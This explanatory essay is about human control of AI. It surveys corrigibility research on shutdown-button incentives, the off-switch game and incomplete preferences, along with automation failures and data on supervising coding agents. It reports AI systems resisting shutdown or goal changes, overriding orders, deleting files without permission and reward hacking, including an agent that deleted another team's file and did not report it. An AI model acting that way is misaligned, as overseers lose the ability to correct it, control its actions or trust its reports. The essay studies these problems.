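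On this account, a person "in the loop" may have no meaningful control, for instance if her job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. People can control a machine without taking part in its individual actions. They can also control it by changing its surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on roads with separate cycle lanes. Control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control over it, which is why she is to blame.

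The difficult part is deciding whose reasons count and at what level. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes moral reasons (such as obeying traffic rules), strategic reasons (going home), tactical reasons (overtaking) and operational reasons (steering). These levels resemble Chin and colleagues' hierarchy of goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can track someone's immediate intentions perfectly and still fail to track her broader reasons. For example, an assistant might schedule every meeting its user asks for and leave her no time for the work the meetings are about.

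People may also feel in control when they are not, or the reverse. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore examines how drivers' sense of control over partly automated cars relates to objective measurements of how they interact with the cars.

### Refusing an order

If control means that a machine tracks a person's reasons, the machine may sometimes serve her best by disobeying. Trainers teach guide dogs to do this. When a blind handler tells her dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog refuses to move. The handler loses control over her next step but keeps control over getting across the road alive, which she cares about much more.

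Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants AI systems to have the same ability and describes a five-step model for it:

1. Know the standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Work out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. Infer how she plans to get it.
4. Check whether the plan fits both her present aim and the standing goals.
5. If it does not, suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order.

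A robot guide that followed these steps could do more than refuse to walk into traffic. Even when the next turn is safe, it might detect that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage and suggest a different one before they set off.

Simple machines already block some commands. Shneiderman gives the example of an aircraft's reverse thrusters, which pilots can engage only after a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. That safeguard follows a fixed rule, so pilots can learn exactly when it will stop them. A robot that has to infer its user's goal will be harder to predict, and it might infer wrongly.

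Mirsky's examples become less reassuring as the machine's autonomy increases. A guide dog that stands still leaves its handler free to choose another crossing, and an unnecessary refusal usually does little harm. In one of Mirsky's examples, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosive materials away from a fire. If it mistook steam for smoke, it could kill someone. At full autonomy, a robot that disobeyed would be rejecting its mission altogether. A machine that overrides people for their own good might also resist being corrected or switched off, which is the problem of corrigibility.

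### Too little time at the top

All these proposals keep people in control by giving them authority over broader goals instead of individual steps. This works only if the people at the top know enough to choose well and have time to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

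- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law of war in that particular place
- whether the mission might require closer human supervision
- whether the general's staff could deactivate the weapon immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. A general who signs the order without understanding the answers has authority over the weapon but fails the tracing condition.

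*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders set out "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system, because it may act too fast for anyone to direct it later. This would help with the shortage of time, but a directive may not suit a situation its author did not foresee.

Ordinary users face a milder version of the problem. Feng and colleagues worry that people who only approve an agent's actions will stop paying attention and agree to everything, and that an agent with harmful aims could exploit this to gain more autonomy. They also note that an agent that needs only a quick click of approval to earn money carries similar risks to one that can earn it alone. *Defining AI Agents* reports a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure of their role when working with agents, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Experiments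 are needed to determine how well trained supervisors perform.

Competitive pressure may also take the choice of autonomy level away from developers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the military advantage of reacting faster may influence how much autonomy armed forces permit. A force that chose to keep its weapons slow would be taking a risk unless its enemies did the same. In such cases the decision belongs less to individual designers than to whoever can set rules for all of them, such as a regulator or the parties to a treaty.

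Yet these objections don't show that the amount of control is fixed. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may keep them from reaching their goals. When MCAS acted on false sensor readings, the pilots lost control of the aircraft, and the software didn't do what its designers wanted either. People and machines can therefore both gain control, as in the camera example, or both fail.

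Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, explains how the answer can be mixed even for one person and one machine. He lists five aspects of control: whether the machine does what a person wants, whether she understands it, and whether she can monitor it, intervene in what it does, and change or stop it. She may have more or less of each, and may keep it only in favourable conditions. Someone who moves from a level 1 agent to a level 5 agent may get better reports but understand less of how the agent produced them and lose nearly every way to intervene. Whether she has more control overall depends on how much each aspect matters for the task. For a background report she might reasonably care most about the result, but for a payment from her savings she would probably want to be able to intervene.

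### Is more control always better?

Nyholm disputes the assumption, common in this debate, that people should want as much control over AI as they can get. He thinks self-control is often good in itself, and that people can sometimes regard an AI system as an extension of their own agency. A hospital that keeps its AI under control would then be exercising a kind of self-control, which is admirable as well as safe. However, controlling another person is usually wrong. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks wanting complete control over a robot that looks and acts like a human is still morally problematic because of what it symbolises.

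This leads to what he calls a control dilemma. It could be dangerous not to control a humanlike robot, but distasteful to control it completely. He mainly recommends not building such robots without a strong reason, such as their use in therapy for autistic children. The dilemma hardly applies to a program that schedules deliveries, because the program doesn't resemble a person.

In a 2023 reply to Nyholm, which Chin and colleagues summarise, Vacek suggests that people should want considerable but limited control over AI, because complete control would defeat the purpose of a machine that is supposed to work things out for itself. Vacek also denies that controlling other people is always wrong. Employers may direct their staff, and teachers their pupils, as long as they stay within their role. An employer may check an employee's work, for example, but not her religious beliefs.

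Vacek's comparison makes the dilemma less severe, but an employee can usually resign and a robot cannot. This difference does not matter if robots have no minds, as Nyholm expects. If some robots did have minds, people would need a better justification for controlling them than employers have for controlling employees.

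## Can a capable machine be built to accept correction?

The people responsible for a machine could let it work alone for months and still control it if it always let them stop it, repair it or change its goals. Researchers call such a machine corrigible. If developers could make capable machines corrigible, more autonomy would not have to mean less control.

It is easy to build a simple machine that accepts correction. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, contains no information about its own off switch and has no way to interfere with it. The problem begins with machines that have both the information and the means to interfere. Most research on such machines is mathematical and concerns idealised agents that always choose whatever best serves their goals. In this research, "the agent prefers A to B" means only that it would choose A over B, so the arguments don't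 depend on machines having feelings.

### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody programs a survival instinct into it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying in operation helps with almost any task, so agents with very different goals could all have a reason to avoid shutdown.

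The same reasoning applies to changes of goal, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015). Suppose programmers want an agent to cure patients but mistakenly reward it for emptying hospital beds. When they try to correct the mistake, the agent evaluates the change by its present goal and judges it to be bad, even if it understands what the programmers intended.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument. An agent can enter a room on its left or one on its right, or it can shut down permanently. Only the rooms lead to further choices. Most goals the agent might have are better served by entering a room, so agents that pursue their goals optimally tend to avoid shutdown.

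However, developers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh its reason to keep running. He adds that the argument matters most where the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

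Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, which assumes that we can infer nothing from an agent's training about how it will behave in situations it has not met. He compares this to expecting that someone who has learned not to steal might well steal an albino snake because she has never seen one unattended. In the evidence Thorstad reviews, some leading models resisted shutdown in artificial tests, but clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

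These objections show that a machine's other goals may outweigh its reason to avoid shutdown, but not that it lacks such a reason. A developer who relies on those other goals has to be sure that training produced them.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a corrigible agent to do more than tolerate shutdown. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it should preserve people's ability to correct it even as it changes itself. To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

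1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its normal task while the shutdown button is unpressed and for shutting down once someone presses it. The second reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its task. If shutting down earns only 2, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 50, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the number of points the agent expected from its task changed.

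A technique called utility indifference keeps the two sides in balance. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent AI could simply take control of the detonator, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a correction *f* on top of its reward for shutting down. For each action *a*,

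*f*(*a*) = E[normal reward | button not pressed, *a*] − E[shutdown reward | button pressed, *a*]

where E means the expected value. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down on command, and it will not give up any of its normal reward to change the chance of a press.

But the same indifference makes the agent careless about whether its successors can be shut down. Suppose it is writing software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take even one extra second, the agent will not do it, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses in a shutdown. The machinery could then keep running after someone switched off the agent.

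The second failure is that an agent can have an incentive to cause its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose the agent will receive 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. It could also build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected reward *given that the button is not pressed* would be 10. The agent maximises this quantity, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. In a more serious case, an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

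Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still had a reason to mislead people would search for methods that the programmers' definition of deception did not cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They noted that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent partway through constructing a building, because stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby. They concluded that nobody yet had a design that met all five requirements.

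### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give a machine an incentive to keep its off switch. Their robot's only aim is to do what is good for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, *U*, may be negative. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

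Acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average, and switching off is worth 0. Now suppose the robot defers to a person who knows *U* and never makes a mistake. She allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either alternative:

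E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose an assistant is considering deleting some old files. Deleting them is worth +10 if their owner no longer needs them and −20 if she does. If the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she doesn't need them, deleting them at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will prevent the deletion if she still needs the files.

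People make mistakes, however. Let *p* be the chance that the action is worth +10, and suppose the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case. Deferring is now worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*.

| Chance that deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate above which the assistant stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | about 43% |
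| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | about 2% |

In the 60% case, an assistant that stops deferring switches itself off, because acting at once would be even worse. In the other two cases, it deletes the files without permission. A better-informed machine therefore has less reason to defer, because it learns less from the person's decision. If it were certain of *U*, it would have no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

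This can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. It is dangerous when the machine is confident and wrong. Suppose the assistant believes that deletion is 99% likely to be good when the evidence supports only 60%, and the owner errs 5% of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it deletes the files. By the correct estimate, acting is worth −2 and deferring 5.3, so the assistant should have given the owner the chance to stop it.

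Developers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose poorly what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Any more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. In their model, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption about her than a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

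The game also assumes that the machine can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

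Another assumption is that the person knows at least as much as the machine about whether the action is good. If the assistant can see that the files are duplicates and their owner can't, it may go ahead without asking her because it expects her to refuse for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the two have different information, the machine sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. This is a serious limitation, since people often use machines because they have information that people lack.

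Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, that an agent's uncertainty helps only if its programmers told it to learn the right thing. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what produces satisfaction. The agent may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

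### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three more general theorems about the shutdown button. The first is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button.

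The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have a preference about when they are shut down. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts before either an early shutdown or a late one, and that for each shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair an early-shutdown outcome with a late one. If the agent were indifferent between finding three facts early and three late, it would have to prefer four late to three early, and three early to two late. Thornley shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so it must have one in at least 30.

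The third theorem concerns patience, meaning a willingness to give up something now for more later. A patient agent will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal early to influence the button afterwards, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. This is a problem because long projects require patience.

Thorstad replies to Thornley that preferences can depend on what people ask for. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop, particularly since an urgent request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. Thornley admits that his first theorem would not apply to an agent averse to tampering, but doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an aversion that was strong and general enough. They therefore disagree mostly about training. Thorstad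 thinks that only an agent remarkably indifferent to people would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, while Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if developers have failed to give the agent the right values.

To find one, he looked for a condition of the theorems that developers could drop, and chose completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to one will make it prefer that one. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she likes mint better with chocolate chips.

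*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to prefer one outcome to another only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. Such an agent, if it values facts, prefers finding five to finding four when both outcomes end on Tuesday, but has no preference between four facts by Tuesday and five by Friday. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent acts as if it could not change its chance of being shut down at any moment. A person who believed the same about death would still work and make plans, but would not wear a seat belt. Even an agent with a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would not use resources to stay switched on.

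In theory, others can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it.

Developers can train these preferences by putting an agent in the same situation repeatedly and giving it less reward each time it chooses the same length of run. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose the length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on small grids where an agent collects coins before shutdown and can press a button to gain extra time. They measured two things:

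- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of run it chose.
- Neutrality is how randomly it chooses the length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two methods and tested them on 200 grids that the agents had not seen in training. The agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than ordinary agents, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

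Thorstad argues that this definition of usefulness hides how much a neutral agent gives up. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the time available, or press the button and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, but both agents score 1 for usefulness. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and the ordinary one would get 100. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised them would always prefer the longer run, and they are trying to remove that preference.

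The loss may be smaller outside such puzzles. When every option leaves some chance of each possible length of run, Thornley's agent picks the option that does best across all the lengths instead of choosing at random, and it ignores how likely each length is. But it still has no reason to give up anything to keep itself running, even when its owner wants it to.

The method is meant for agents advanced enough to resist shutdown, but Cullen and colleagues tested it on less advanced ones. They call their results early evidence and consider experiments in larger, more realistic environments a priority. Thornley calls his proposal a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. The proposal also covers only shutdown, so an agent could let people switch it off and still resist attempts to change its goals.

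### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University aimed to satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward can do so in every environment where an agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward and reach disasters that the reward wrongly counts as good. He therefore gives the agent five separate values, in order of priority:

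1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five, but the weights ensure that it never gains by acting without approval, however much that would help with the task. This is possible because Nayebi caps the reward for the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours a related idea, "non-Archimedean" utilities, which allow one value to outweigh any amount of another.

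Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, the agent will always wait for approval, leave the off switch alone and tell the truth. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it does so even when it is certain that it is right and knows that the person makes mistakes. This protects people from an overconfident machine, but a car controlled by such an agent would also wait for a toddler's approval. Nayebi accepts that corrigibility and benefit are different, and proves that an agent can have either without the other. His proof that people benefit on average assumes that the person reliably switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than shutting it down would.

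This solution does not show that a machine can be both highly autonomous and corrigible. An agent that asks permission before every action has very little autonomy, however capable it is. Its owner could approve a whole project at once, but the guarantee would then cover only the decision to start the project, not each step.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that take many steps, create other agents and learn their five values imperfectly. He gives an upper limit on the chance that such an agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But the theorem holds only under very restrictive conditions. Let *γ* be the value the agent places on a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now, and let *B* be the most that the agent's combined values can be worth in one step. Each safety margin must be larger than 2*Bγ*/(1 − *γ*). The margin that protects against irreversible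 effects cannot exceed the weight on that value, and *B* is more than four times that weight, so *γ* must be below one-ninth. An agent that values the future so little would be nearly useless for long projects, which is the conflict with patience that Thornley identified.

The limit on failure also becomes more than nine times weaker with each additional step. After ten steps, it multiplies the learning errors by more than 400 million. The theorem therefore gives almost no assurance about long tasks, though this does not mean that such agents are likely to fail.

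Attackers may also alter an agent after its developers release it. Nayebi proves that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for every agent. However, he also proves that an inspector can efficiently check a limited number of steps while keeping the agent's internal details private. He considers this practical for tests about as long as those developers already run, which involve thousands of words or word fragments. An agent that passes could still disobey after the last step checked.

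*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, infers from research on corrigibility that regulators should not depend on an agent's willingness to stop. It recommends permissions that limit what the agent can do and outside safeguards that work without its cooperation. For example, a bank could cap the total amount an agent can pay out each day, so that an agent that ignored every order to stop could lose only a limited amount before someone cut off its access.

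## What happens to supervision as machines do more?

Whether people lose control as machines take over more of their work depends partly on how well people supervise machines, so theorems about idealised agents cannot settle the question. Psychologists were studying this kind of supervision long before AI agents existed. Yampolskiy drew his curve of falling control without data, but researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence about plant operators, drivers and programmers, and about how often AI agents break the rules of their tasks.

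### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains that engineers who automate industrial plants often see the operator as unreliable and try to replace her. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so she is left with the rest. Usually she has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

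Taking over from a machine is hard for someone who is out of practice. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the output gets there smoothly. A beginner overshoots and corrects too much, so the output swings around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from her own corrections. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over when the process is already behaving abnormally.

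Knowledge fades in the same way. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time.

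Watching is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. To keep operators alert, some managers make them write down the readings, but this doesn't help much because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

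Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice cannot solve. When a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks her to check those decisions, it gives her what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, so she can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail when it differs from the computer's decision.

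People can supervise some decisions they could not have made themselves, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, someone who cannot cut a key can still check whether it opens a lock. People can supervise such decisions if the results appear quickly and can be undone. Supervision is much harder if the results take years to appear, or if only an expert could recognise a bad one.

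Bainbridge suggested several remedies:

- Operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.
- The computer could make its decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.
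- If a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't provide a reliable one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

These remedies cost money, and simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. Employers will be tempted to spend less on it. Much of the loss of skill therefore depends on what employers are willing to pay for and is not an unavoidable effect of automation.

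### Better routine work, worse rescues

*Ironies of Automation* mostly explains why supervision fails and does not measure how often. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) measured how automation affects performance in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people with more automation performed worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely once machines went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

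Whether this is a loss of control depends on how often the automation fails and what a failure costs. Suppose, for example, that more automation raises the success rate on routine tasks from 95% to 99%, but lowers the success rate when the automation fails from 90% to 60%. If it fails in one task out of 100, the overall success rates are:

- with less automation, 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 95.0%
- with more automation, 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 98.6%

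On these figures, more automation helps people reach their goals more often unless it fails in more than about 12% of tasks. But this calculation counts every task equally. If a failed rescue kills someone and a failed routine task wastes ten minutes, less automation could be better even though it succeeds less often.

The meta-analysis is the best evidence in this section for the trade-off claim, because the experiments varied the degree of automation and measured the effects. It supports a more limited claim, that people become worse at taking over when a machine fails as the machine does more. It doesn't show that this must happen with every design. A supervisor who practised taking over every week, for example, might be an exception to the pattern across the 18 experiments.

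### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

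| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised the danger, but a built-in delay of one second held back its response |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
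| 0.02 seconds | The employee took hold of the steering wheel |

A car travelling at about 40 miles an hour covers roughly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the employee had been looking down at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. It had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

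The NTSB named the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

Uber had asked its employee to spend hours watching for a rare event, a task Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier. This doesn't excuse using a phone, but an employer can expect some of its staff to become distracted if the car nearly always drives safely without them.

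One crash is not enough to show how often supervision fails, and the Tempe crash is poor evidence that less automation is always the answer. Uber had switched off an automatic brake that might have helped, leaving a distracted employee as the only backup. Herzberg might have lived if the car had been less automated, so that the employee had to drive it herself, or more automated, with the manufacturer's automatic braking left on.

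### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents also have to decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how they do this, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and from businesses that connect their own programs to Anthropic's models.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, while more experienced users stopped it in around 9%.

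Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

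This is good evidence that oversight changed in kind, but it doesn't show whether people had more or less control afterwards. That would require measuring how many of the agent's mistakes users caught and how many they missed. A user who interrupts twice as often may be watching more carefully, or she may be giving the agent harder tasks where it makes more mistakes, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

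Requiring a user to approve every action is not necessarily safer. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and she will have no sign that she has stopped checking. Her approvals would then be no more useful as a check than the numbers that Bainbridge's operators copied into their logs. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if users find it less tiresome, but its advice is consistent with what psychologists know about attention.

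The agent also did some of the supervising. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A user can benefit from this without watching every step, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure. Anthropic did not establish that Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

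Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in the agent's work fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If control means reaching one's goals, autonomy and control seem to have risen together. However, Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and the agent became more capable during the period, so greater autonomy may not have caused the improvement.

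The longest stretches of work also grew. In about three months, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working time per turn, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that users were also choosing to allow more autonomy, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a decision separate from capability.

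Among businesses that built their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

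Nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where supervision is unusually easy because people can run a program and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift towards looser oversight to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, it is hard to tell whether people are checking well. A 2025 study by Sarkar, cited by Anthropic, found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. These developers may give better instructions and receive better code, or they may have stopped reading it as carefully.

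Attention is likely to matter more as people spend more time with agents. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is a long time to stay alert for a rare mistake, although the half-hour limit may not apply directly because a coding agent gives its user more to look at than a quiet control panel does.

### How often agents cheat

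People need to supervise a machine less closely if it does what they asked. One sign that it doesn't is reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models did this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

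The rates differed enormously:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

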